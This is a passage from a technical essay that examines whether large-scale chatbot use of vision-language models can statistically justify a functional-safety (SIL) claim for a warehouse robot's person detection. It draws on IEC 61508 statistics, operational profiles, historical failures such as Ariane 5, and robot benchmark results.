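*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same limits for ASIL C and D but limits ten times looser for A and B, so an integrator should check the A and B limits in the current edition.

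Lowering the confidence from 95% to 70% cuts the required hours by a factor of 2.5, but a component exactly at the limit would then pass 30% of the time instead of 5%. According to Analog Devices, IEC 61508 uses the calculation to show that systematic faults are under control, whereas the car standard uses it to show a low overall failure rate from random and systematic causes together.

Even at 70% confidence, the hours are hard to collect. According to Schlummer, carmakers often assume that a car runs for 400 hours a year, so 1.2 billion hours would take 3 million cars a full year. For a component that has not yet had an incident, the standard provides interim limits three times as high, which lowers the ASIL D requirement to about 400 million hours at the same confidence. Schlummer points out that the standard gives no reason for the factor of three. The standard also requires each unit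 in the sample to have operated for at least a year, so the total cannot be made up of many very short trials.

The railway standard EN 50129 does not follow the formula. For its two highest integrity levels, it recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard does not explain these numbers. At 95% confidence, a million failure-free hours supports a claim of about three dangerous failures per million hours, which is SIL 1 in IEC 61508.

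### When the rule applies

The formula assumes that dangerous failures are rare and independent of one another, that conditions stay the same, and that the software doesn't change. It also assumes that every failure is detected and that the robot's inputs will be distributed like those in the record.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that a failure rate can make sense for software because the inputs may arrive at random, though some engineers object that all software failures are systematic. The VLM's weights never change, but nobody can predict when a person will next crouch behind a pallet in poor light. Its misses therefore come at irregular times, and one can ask how often they occur on average.

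Schäbe and Braband use a limit theorem to argue that the assumptions need to hold only approximately. They count how often inputs trigger each fault in a program. The times between triggers can follow almost any pattern. If there are many faults, each one is rarely triggered, and they are independent, the total count behaves like a Poisson process, for which the formula above is correct. They compare this with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent effects tends towards a bell curve whatever the individual effects look like. The argument also requires that random outside events trigger the faults, that the pattern of triggering stays constant, and that someone restarts the system after a failure.

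A VLM has no list of separate bugs, but the argument can be adapted by treating each kind of scene the model handles badly as one fault. People in dark coats in dim aisles would be one fault, and people half hidden by shrink-wrapped pallets another. The theorem helps if there are many such weaknesses and each is rare, but much less if one weakness causes most of the failures and depends on something that changes, such as low winter sun through the loading doors. A record collected between April and September would then underestimate the failure rate, however many hours it contained.

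Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption of a constant failure probability for most software. In one of their examples, a program with a 16-bit counter works correctly 65,535 times and fails the next time, when the counter returns to zero. In another, a program with a leap-year fault starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failure, and fails on 29 February 2020. The counter fault does not apply to a VLM that receives one picture and a fixed prompt with nothing in its memory, although it may apply to the ordinary software around it. The leap-year example is harder to dismiss because it involves a change in the environment that had not happened during the trial.

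Ladkin and Littlewood accept the mathematics but warn against "plugging in the numbers", which means using total operating hours to look up a SIL in the table. They say this generally will not work because the conditions did not hold when the hours were collected. In their operating-system example, one trial lasts from switching the computer on to switching it off, and everything the system receives in between is a single input. The same sequence will almost never occur twice, so the client cannot show that future inputs will follow the past distribution. Ladkin (2016), in a talk also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, lists putting numbers into the Annex D table among the things that do not work. His example of what does work is evaluating a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown that has to succeed 999 times in 1,000, given detailed logs and no hidden failures.

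A VLM can meet two of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for the calculation more easily than an operating system can. The software must return to a defined starting state after every demand, which a VLM can do. The same input must also always produce the same output, which an integrator can largely achieve by running the model on fixed hardware and having it always choose the most probable word.

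The unit of counting matters too. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband consider a proven-in-use claim made the day before the first incident. They assume 20 machine-years of use in total, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day, which makes 100,000 treatments, half of them before that date. They count each of those 50,000 earlier treatments as one flawless operating hour. The claim fails because SIL 1 needs 300,000 hours.

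This counts each treatment as an hour. With eight-hour days, the machines would have run for about 20,000 hours by then, and the claim would have fallen further short. The column for demands doesn't apply to a machine that treats 20 patients a day, because it is for functions that act less than once a year. Someone who used it anyway would have found that 50,000 treatments exceeded the 46,000 demands SIL 3 needs at 99% confidence. The same mistake would be easy to make with a VLM, because people naturally count its use in questions rather than hours.

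The Therac-25 also shows how conditions of use can change over time. One of its faults was present from the start but appeared only when an operator typed a particular unusual sequence within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the machine became more dangerous as they gained experience.

### The warehouse robot's target

At the warehouse robot's 3,600 questions an hour, the SIL 2 limit allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per question. The integrator needs about 11 billion questions in a row without a dangerous failure for 95% confidence, and about 17 billion for 99%. The 95% figure is equivalent to 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take one robot 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 robots about 125 days. By the stricter figure in Annex D, the fleet would need three years and five months.

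The 11 billion questions include about 108 million real demands, and the model must handle all of them without a miss. That is three times the 36 million calculated earlier, which was only the average number of demands between misses at the permitted limit.

These numbers assume that the questions are independent, but questions about successive camera frames are not. If a model notices a kneeling worker in the first frame, noticing the same worker in the twentieth adds little evidence. If every frame counted as new evidence, the integrator could get 30 times as much by taking 30 pictures a second instead of one.

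Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, acknowledge the same problem for a monitor in an automated car. They write that successive decisions may be linked and that independence is at best an approximation. In an Annex D example, an assessor makes a large allowance for such problems. A program has run 7.5 million times, but IEC assumes that only one run in a hundred meets the conditions, so it counts 75,000.

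The integrator can avoid part of the problem by counting encounters with people instead of frames. If each person stays in view for 20 frames, the 36 demands an hour amount to 1.8 encounters. The limit becomes one missed encounter in 1.8 million, and a record with no misses must cover 5.4 million encounters. Collecting them still takes 3 million robot hours. But encounters can also resemble each other, because the same thirty people may work every shift in the same yellow vests.

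Photographs from chat users are better evidence than robot video in this respect, because two strangers' holiday pictures have much less in common than two frames taken a second apart. If ChatGPT's users sent 36 million pictures of people a week, as estimated earlier, they would supply 108 million in three weeks.

### Were the failures rare enough?

A large number of uses helps only if almost none of them failed. Suppose a VLM answers 1% of ordinary questions about pictures wrongly. This figure is an assumption, and the real one depends on the model, the question and the picture. A billion uses would then contain about ten million wrong answers, and a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is between 0.9994% and 1.0006%. That estimate would be very precise, but it would show that the model is wrong far too often.

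The next table assumes a billion independent pictures of a person in the robot's path and shows what different miss rates would mean for the robot if it faces 36 demands an hour.

| Assumed misses per picture of a person | Misses in a billion pictures | Miss rate compared with the SIL 2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 360,000 times too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 3,600 times too high |
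| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 36 times too high |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | About a third of the limit |

A supporter of the argument can fairly reply that most errors are not dangerous. If a chatbot miscounts the chairs in a photograph or misreads a street sign, the mistake has no bearing on the robot's safety. Detecting a person in an aisle is also much easier than answering many of the questions people ask. The 1% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model would miss a person.

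This is a good reason not to use the overall error rate against the model, but it does not establish the low rate that the fifth premise needs. Suppose the model made some error on 1% of a billion pictures of people. For the claim to succeed, no more than one error in 360,000 could be a missed person. By the chi-squared formula, showing this at 95% confidence would require at most 18 such misses in the whole record. Somebody would have to sort through ten million errors to find them, and wrongly classifying even one error in a million as harmless could hide ten misses.

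The record must therefore keep misses separate from false alarms. Using conservative Bayesian methods, Salako and Muhammad found that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Their example is a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. Two misses in that many decisions support a claim of no better than about one miss in 8,000 at 95% confidence.

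The robot gets several chances to see each person, but these help less than they would if successive frames were independent. If it missed 1% of people in a single frame, it would miss the same person in five independent frames only once in ten billion encounters, comfortably below the limit. But if one miss in twenty has a lasting cause, such as a pallet hiding most of the person, the robot misses at least one person in 2,000 for as long as that cause lasts. To find out how much the extra chances help, an integrator has to measure how often the model misses the same person several times in a row, which is impossible with a chat user's single photograph.

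## Operational profile: when past use predicts future use

A record of past use predicts a component's future failures only if the component receives the same kinds of input about as often as before. An operational profile lists the kinds of input and conditions a component operates under and how often each occurs. A vision-language model's profile in a chat product might include screenshots, menus and holiday pictures, while its profile in the warehouse robot would consist of aisles, pallets and people at work.

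Suppose an engineer sorts all possible inputs into m classes that do not overlap. Class i makes up a share pᵢ of the use, and the component fails on a fraction qᵢ of the inputs in that class. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, write the overall probability of failure as a weighted average:

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

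The values of q depend on the component, and the values of p depend on who uses it and for what. Using the component for a new task can change Q a great deal, even if its weights stay the same.

### An example with three kinds of picture

All the numbers in this example are assumed. People use a VLM in chat for documents, ordinary photographs and, very rarely, dim robot-camera views of partly hidden people. The same model in a robot is never given documents, and 30% of its images are these dim views.

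| Kind of picture | Share of chat use | Share of robot use | Failures per picture | Contribution to chat failure rate | Contribution to robot failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 60% | 0% | 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Ordinary photographs | 39.99% | 70% | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dim views | 0.01% | 30% | 10⁻¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻² |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻² |

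The model fails about 15 times in a million uses in chat, but on 3% of pictures in the robot, about 2,000 times as often.

A billion chat uses would contain about 14,600 failures, of which 10,000 would come from dim views. Someone could spot this problem by sorting the failures by kind of picture, but not from the total alone, because 14,600 failures are compatible with any failure rate for dim views between zero and about 15%.

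### How much of the record is relevant

A billion chat uses contain only 100,000 dim views. If the model had handled all of these correctly, the rule for clean records would give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on its failure rate on dim views at 95% confidence, provided these views resembled the robot's. The other 999.9 million uses would not lower that bound.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive a general rule for this situation. Let nᵢ be the number of past uses in class i. The expected number of failures in the record is the sum of all the products qᵢnᵢ, and a clean record is compatible at 95% confidence with an expected number of up to 3.0. The assessor does not know which classes those failures would have belonged to, so they assume the worst case. This is the class that will be most common in the new use compared with its count in the record. The bound is then

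Q ≤ 3.0 × (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the shares in the new use. Equivalently, the assessor can divide the size of the record by a scale factor, which is the largest ratio of a class's new share to its old share. For dim views this ratio is 0.30/0.0001, or 3,000. A billion clean chat uses are therefore worth only about 333,000 uses in the robot, and the bound is 9 × 10⁻⁶ failures per picture. If every picture is a demand and the robot faces 36 demands an hour, that allows about 320 times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2, and 32 times as many as SIL 1.

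Bishop and Povyakalo also show that a few extra tests can make a failure bound much less sensitive to a change in use. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which supports an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on its failure probability, but only six of the tests belong to one rare class. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound becomes 40 times worse by an exact calculation and 51 times worse by the simple rule. With 300 more tests of the rare class, the bound becomes only 2.2 times worse.

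The warehouse integrator could try the same remedy. SIL 2 requires 108 million demands without a miss, so with the robot's profile about 76 million would have to be ordinary views and 32 million dim ones. Even if chat use supplied all the ordinary views, the dim ones would still be missing. The robot meets about 11 dim views an hour, so collecting them would take 3 million robot hours, the same as without any chat record. The chat record saves time only if the integrator can stage dim scenes faster than they occur in normal work.

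### Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, one active and one on standby, to measure its attitude and movement. Their design and software were almost the same as on Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this feature allowed the launch team to restart a countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want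 to change software that worked well.

The alignment code converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the horizontal value could not reach the limit during those 40 seconds.

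Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds the conversion failed in the standby unit, and the unit shut down. The active unit, running the same software, failed about 0.05 seconds later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

High horizontal velocity during alignment had a share of zero in Ariane 4's profile and was certain to occur on Ariane 5. The scale factor is therefore infinite, and no number of additional Ariane 4 flights would have helped. Schäbe and Braband credit the software with 116 error-free missions of about an hour each, which is generous because some of those flights took place after the accident. They note that this experience is far too little for any SIL claim, and that the change of environment would have invalidated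 a claim anyway.

The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The supplier did not test the unit for Ariane 5's trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. The partners also replaced the real units with software models in the system simulations, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The Board found "a definite risk" in relying on separate qualification or on previous use on Ariane 4. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include running this kind of ground test with real trajectories and switching off the alignment function after lift-off.

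The Ariane engineers could have calculated the new horizontal velocity and compared it with the limit in the code. A robot builder cannot make the same check for a VLM, because nobody knows which properties of an image make the model fail, or at what values.

### Ladkin's temperature sensor

A component can also fail in a new use without leaving its specified range. Ladkin's hypothetical temperature sensor, with half a million failure-free hours, is an example. Over the past year, the maker has installed 100 sensors with version 1.4 of the software in plants where the air is normally at about 100°C and 95% humidity. Occasionally something goes wrong and the air reaches 500°C, with full humidity and caustic substances. The plant then shuts down, and the sensor's software starts afresh when the plant restarts.

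A new customer's plant reaches the extreme conditions for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification covers these conditions, so an assessor accepts the new use as "sufficiently similar". The maker also has to fit new peripheral chips because the old ones are out of production. It has thorough evidence that the new chips will carry out the old instructions in exactly the same way.

But the new chips are more sensitive to the environment and report errors more often. Sometimes four errors arrive at once, which had never happened in the software's earlier use. The memory for logging them is slightly too small, and the third time this happens, the log overflows and the software crashes. In the old plants, a shutdown had always cleared the memory before the log could overflow. In the new plant, the sensor fails dangerously about once every two weeks, about 300 times the rate SIL 1 allows.

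An engineer who compared the temperature ranges of the two jobs would have found no difference. The failures depended on how long the extreme conditions lasted, whether a restart followed, and a change of chip that seemed harmless. The classes in a profile therefore have to reflect whatever makes the component fail, and the maker learned this only from the failures.

In Ladkin's story, the maker fixes the logging software and sells 100 sensors with version 1.5 to plants like the new one. After a year, the maker again has half a million failure-free hours. This time the hours support a SIL 1 claim for the next such plant, because they come from similar conditions.

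### How alike is alike enough?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allowed the assessor's decision in this story. Ladkin reports that the standard's software part requires only a "sufficiently similar" specified use. Omron cites comparable wording from Part 2, which requires the previous conditions to be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close". If they differ at all, the claimant has to add analysis and testing. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that the calculation in Annex D is stricter because it assumes equal distributions.

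Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the new application must be identical, "not merely similar", to the distribution in past use. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it gives a technician internal data and stops performing its normal function. The operating record does not include this mode because nobody considers maintenance normal use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will keep failing there, although the two profiles differ in only one point.

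*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) extends the condition to the software's surroundings. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly, even though a list of its intended inputs would not have included GPS.

IEC's technical specification is strict because it includes the same-frequency condition. In the message that Loebl quotes, Ladkin says the German committee aimed to ensure that the relevant statistical properties of future use are identical to those of the recorded past use.

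Schäbe and Braband's condition is weaker. In their model, the inputs in two jobs can differ as long as they trigger failures with the same distribution over time. In practice, they require similar components in similar environments that are typical of the component's use. They are right that the inputs need not be identical, since a sensor that works equally well at 20 and 25 degrees will not fail more often when the temperature changes from one to the other. But to confirm that failures are triggered equally often, a claimant must know what triggers them, and a record without failures does not show this. The claimant therefore still has to compare the inputs.

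The argument continues. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, notes that nobody has systematically studied how systematic failures affect the use of probability models when conditions change. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) defends statistical evaluation against Daniels and Tudor, arguing that their examples break the conditions for using the model. Their program with the leap-year fault fits this reply, because its trial did not include 29 February.

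Bishop and Povyakalo's rule offers a way between the two positions because it measures how much each difference can weaken the record. If a class becomes twice as common, the claimant loses at most half the record. If a class is new, as in the maintenance-mode example, the record cannot support a useful claim unless that class is extremely rare in the new job. The rule is easy to get wrong. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives a bound of about 2 in 1,000 for Bishop and Povyakalo's five-class example, but they show that the true bound is 40 in 1,000.

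Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, account for an assessor's doubts that tests are independent and identically distributed, and still obtain a conservative bound from a record with no failures. This method could help when chat pictures are repeated or related, but it would not make up for the dimly lit views missing from the record.

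### Can anyone divide a VLM's inputs into classes?

Bishop and Povyakalo developed their method for nuclear protection systems. At the British power station Sizewell B, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on such a system to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 demands. Engineers already have a list of the events that should shut down a reactor, but they have no such list for a VLM.

An older method uses the program's structure instead. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a failure bound according to how often each segment of code runs. In one small example, testing sends 99% of runs down one branch of a program and 1% down the other. If real use splits them evenly, the bound becomes 17 times worse. The method assumes that each fault sits in a single segment and that the pattern of executed segments captures the profile. A typical VLM runs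 the same code for a holiday snapshot as for a dark aisle, so the method would wrongly leave the bound unchanged.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the profile of an image classifier as a probability density over all possible inputs. The weighted average then becomes an integral:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

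Op(x) describes how likely picture x is to come next, and I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The definition needs no classes, but nobody can evaluate the integral directly. Dong and colleagues estimate Op(x) from a set of operational pictures, estimate how often the model misclassifies small variations of each picture, and combine the two estimates. In the image datasets they cite, pictures with different correct labels are far enough apart that a small variation does not change the correct label.

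This is a promising way to assess a vision model for a known job, but the pictures have to be statistically representative of that job. A robot builder would therefore need pictures from the robot, because small variations of an unrelated photograph, such as one of a beach, would not cover a scene like a warehouse aisle.

The remaining option is to sort pictures by content, such as lighting and distance, but the mix of pictures within each class can still differ between chat and the robot. Suppose the model misses one person in 1,000 in dim views where the head is visible, and one in five where it is hidden. If the head is visible in 99% of the dim pictures from chat, the failure rate for that class is 0.3%. If it is visible in only half of the robot's dim pictures, the rate is 10%. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule assumes that each class has the same failure rate in both jobs, so it does not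 account for this difference.

Finer classes reduce the problem, but a single class that is rare in the chat record can then make the bound too high. Five properties with four levels each give 1,024 classes, and the rule depends on the worst of them. If one class makes up 1% of the robot's demands and appears ten times in the chat record, the bound is 3 in 1,000, about 100,000 times too high for SIL 2. Someone would also have to count the chat pictures in every class.

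### Does the model's generality answer the objection?

A defender of wide use can object that VLMs differ from the Ariane rocket software, which had one fixed limit and failed on everything beyond it. A VLM is trained on a huge variety of pictures and can often handle scenes that were not among them. Its users also send it many strange pictures, so its record may well include classes of picture that an ordinary product's record would lack. In a billion uses, a class with a share of one in a million would appear 1,000 times.

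The record's breadth is an advantage, since Bishop and Povyakalo's calculations show how much a few hundred tests of a rare class can help. But 1,000 examples without a failure only bound the failure rate in that class at 3 in 1,000.

The model's ability to generalise is harder to count as evidence. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out that learning from examples is induction, which can lead from true observations to false conclusions. They propose giving each model an "applicability domain" within which its error rates must stay below set limits. The model may interpolate between familiar cases but not extrapolate beyond them, and it may give no answer outside the domain. They also suggest separate distributions for different contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city.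 A VLM that works in both places may still fail more often in one of them.

The calculation could include generality as a limit on how much worse the model performs on one class than on another. Suppose that all 400 million ordinary chat photographs showed people and the model detected every one. Its miss rate on ordinary views would then be at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, at 95% confidence. If the integrator could also show that the model is never more than ten times worse on dim views, the overall rate in the robot would be at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, almost exactly the SIL 2 limit of one miss in 36 million demands.

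A proven factor of ten would therefore be enough, but the factor in the three-picture example was 10,000. To confirm by direct testing that the miss rate on dim views is no higher than 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, the integrator would need 40 million dim views without a miss, more than the 32 million that the chat record was supposed to replace. A developer could instead measure the factor on very difficult pictures, where misses are common enough to count, but the assumption that it also holds for easier ones would have to be justified.

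## How chatbot and captioning use differs from use in a robot

The third premise of the argument from wide use is that the conditions of use were similar enough. When a VLM moves from a chat window to a robot, the mix of inputs, the question, the form of the answer, the time allowed for it and the consequences of a mistake all change. Some of these differences may be harmless, so they are worth examining one at a time.

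### What people send and what a robot sees

People use ChatGPT mostly through text. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations from when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia tasks made up 7% of messages, compared with 24% each for writing and seeking information. The 7% includes requests to generate pictures, so questions about a picture the user supplies are probably rarer.

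*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes 200,000 conversations about pictures between 73,000 users and 45 models, collected on Chatbot Arena, a free website for comparing models. Most questions required the model to read text in the picture. Many were homework problems or questions about diagrams, and users also asked about code, tables, paintings, places and jokes. About 15% of the conversations used a stock picture supplied by the site, such as a cartoon or a chart. The data are from 2024, and Chou and colleagues think most of the users worked in technical fields. Ordinary ChatGPT users may therefore send more snapshots, but there is no obvious reason for them to send many pictures of warehouse aisles.

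Chou and colleagues used an automatic detector to remove content with human faces before publishing the conversations. This protects users' privacy, but it also removes most of the pictures a safety engineer would want to count. An outside assessor therefore cannot use this dataset to estimate how often chat users send pictures of people, or of people crouching in poor light.

Chatbot and robot images are also taken differently. A chat user chooses the subject, holds the phone still and takes another picture if the first is blurred. A robot's camera records whatever is in front of it, often while moving, from wherever the designer found room to mount it. A camera on the wrist may see little except the gripper and the object it holds. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials with GPT-6 Astra, a held tube blocked one wrist camera, and the model had to move the other arm to see the rack. It did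 so, but its instructions had advised using an idle wrist camera this way.

Unusual viewpoints can also cause errors even when a model identifies the objects correctly. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) describe a simulated collision in which a wall filled the view of a robot's gripper camera. The model's output stated that the robot's body was behind the camera, so the wall was not touching the robot. Questions about holiday photos would rarely reveal this error, because people seldom ask whether the camera has hit something.

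### Describing a scene and judging space

Captioning requires a model to describe what is in a picture. Use in a robot also requires it to work out how far away things are, which space is free and whether the robot is about to touch something. Google's *Gemini Robotics* report (2025) introduced ERQA, a test of such skills with 400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as spatial relations, trajectories and combining several camera views. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026) reports that six VLMs intended for robots score between 88% and 92% on CV-Bench, a more general test of visual perception, but between 46% and 61% on ERQA.

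Scores are higher on a newer test, *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026), which has 1,766 questions about 711 robot-related images. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 83.4% correctly, and the 8-billion-parameter version, a more realistic size for a robot, answered 81.9%. Most of the images come from the original ERQA, so the higher scores may have more to do with the questions, which GPT-4o generated, than with the images. The larger model scored only 46.7% on questions about the order of events and 60% on path planning. But every model's score in these two categories is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each category has about 15 questions, too few for a firm conclusion.

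Wang and colleagues tested models on a job much closer to the warehouse robot's. They simulated 2,940 episodes of a robot and a person sharing an indoor space and drew 450 short clips for each of two tasks. In the first, the model had to classify the robot as safe, touching its surroundings, or touching a person. In the second, it had to warn of a collision up to about a second ahead. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the predecessor of Google's ER 2.

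On a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, the best model reached 56% on the first task and 51% on the second. A human expert judging the same kind of clips reached 74% and 75% with the help of outside cameras. On average across the test conditions, the models recognised 39% of collisions with a person and 57% of imminent ones. GPT-5.5 also raised an alarm in 77% of near misses when it had no outside view, so its missed collisions were not due to a general tendency to give too few warnings.

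The simulator's artificial pictures could have caused these errors, so Wang and colleagues repeated the test with real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people. The recordings contained no collisions, and GPT-5.5 only had to tell whether the robot and a person were less than a metre apart. It was right 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Its answers matched its own distance estimates in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured distances.

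These results don't apply directly to the warehouse robot, because OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models and the warehouse question is easier. It concerns a person's presence, not contact, and Wang and colleagues report that the models' main errors were not failures to see objects. But the model must still judge whether the person is *in the robot's path*, which requires relating the person's position to the robot's width and direction of travel. This is the kind of judgement these models made badly.

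A model can also recognise a danger described in text but miss it in video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark built from American hospital injury reports. Given 319 written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. With generated videos of similar accidents, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude. In another part of the benchmark, the models were given a robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked to point to suitable objects in a picture. Their answers broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

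These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The gap between text and video is still a reason for caution about chat records, which are mostly text. A model's long record of sensible written advice about ladders and hot pans is little evidence that it will notice a pan handle sticking out in a video. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar split in simulated tasks. Commercial models generally succeeded in more than half of the planning tasks, but the best of them managed only 34.9% of the tasks that required searching for something.

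### Words, movements and internal activations

The warehouse robot also uses text output, but it needs only a "yes" or "no", and people seldom ask for one-word answers in ordinary chat. The average answer in Chou and colleagues' collection was 634 tokens. A long answer may describe the shelves and the floor first and still mention a person in its third sentence, but a model limited to one word cannot add anything it left out.

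The gap is wider when the model has to choose movements. In one documented episode of a tile game, one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra picked the tile that matched its opponent's play, so it had understood the game. A chat user who asked which tile to play would have counted that answer as a success. But Astra completed the task in none of its 50 trials, while the best trained robot policy succeeded in 90%.

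Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, found the same unevenness in more than 2,000 trials of Astra. It succeeded in 76.0% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0, an established set of simulated tasks, but in only 11.1% on a new set that required precise alignment and coordinated turning. The new tasks had deliberately simple instructions, so poor language understanding does not explain the low score there. On real robots, Astra handled simple pick-and-place jobs reliably and succeeded in 40% of trials overall. Some failures involved unsafe grasps.

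When a VLM serves as a backbone, the robot uses the model's internal activations, which users have never judged. *VLM4VLA* reported that the vision encoder needs to be retrained, which suggests that these activations are poorly suited to control. Freezing the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B during robot training reduced the policy's success rate on one set of tasks from 46.8% to 25.5%.

The test took place in a simulator, so the encoder might have needed retraining only because the pictures looked artificial. To check this, *VLM4VLA* first trained another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to predict robot actions from real photographs, then built a policy on it with the encoder frozen. The policy succeeded in 27.6% of trials without the first step, 28.0% when the encoder was also frozen during that step, and 45.7% when the encoder was free to change during it. The encoder therefore needed retraining even with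 real photographs, because it had learned features that help to answer questions and control needed different ones.

### Answers that arrive too late

A correct answer that takes ten seconds is still correct for a chat user, but the warehouse robot travels 15 metres in that time, so the answer describes a place it has already left. A late "yes" is a dangerous failure for the robot, but it would appear as a success in a chat record.

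Delays of this size do occur. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-6 Luna as a checker that decides from camera images whether a robot's next action is safe, and it took about 20 seconds per decision. They also cite an NVIDIA test in which each call to GPT-6 Astra took about 285 times as long as a call to π0.5, a robot policy from Physical Intelligence. ER 2 is much faster. But when Hansen and Xu tested how accurately it could find when an event happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the average error was 0.96 seconds. The warehouse robot would travel 1.4 metres in that time.

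A network connection adds delay. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot. Its rules forbid movement when a person is within half a metre, but allow 500 milliseconds for the round trip to a cloud service. The warehouse robot would travel 75 centimetres in that time, which is more than the half-metre limit.

An integrator can meet a robot's response deadline by using a smaller model or giving the model less time to reason, but either choice makes the record of chatbot use less relevant to the robot. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models generally scored lower on physical safety and that all models benefited from more time to reason. A record in which the model often reasoned for several seconds would therefore overstate the safety of a robot that needs an answer at once, even if the chatbot and the robot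 used the same weights.

### What happens after a wrong answer

Someone who gets a wrong caption can usually see the picture and knows more about the situation than the model, so they can correct or ignore the error before it causes harm. In the warehouse robot, nobody checks the model's answer before the software uses it to drive or stop. A low number of injuries among chat users may therefore reflect people catching the model's errors, so it doesn't show that the errors are rare.

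Zhu and colleagues tested six current models controlling robot arms, using 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on real hardware. They counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or created a clear danger, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The tasks deliberately included hazards, so these rates do not predict how often a robot would do harm in normal use. But they show that models that hundreds of millions of people use without physical injury can behave dangerously when they control a robot arm.

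A robot's actions also determine what it sees next. If the warehouse robot misses a person, it drives on, and its next picture shows the same person closer, perhaps with only a jacket and part of a shelf in view. After a chatbot makes the same mistake, the user's next photograph will probably show something else. The model's mistakes in the robot therefore lead to kinds of picture that are rare in chat, and that would also be missing from an operational profile based on recordings of a robot that always stopped in time.

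### Do general scores predict robot performance?

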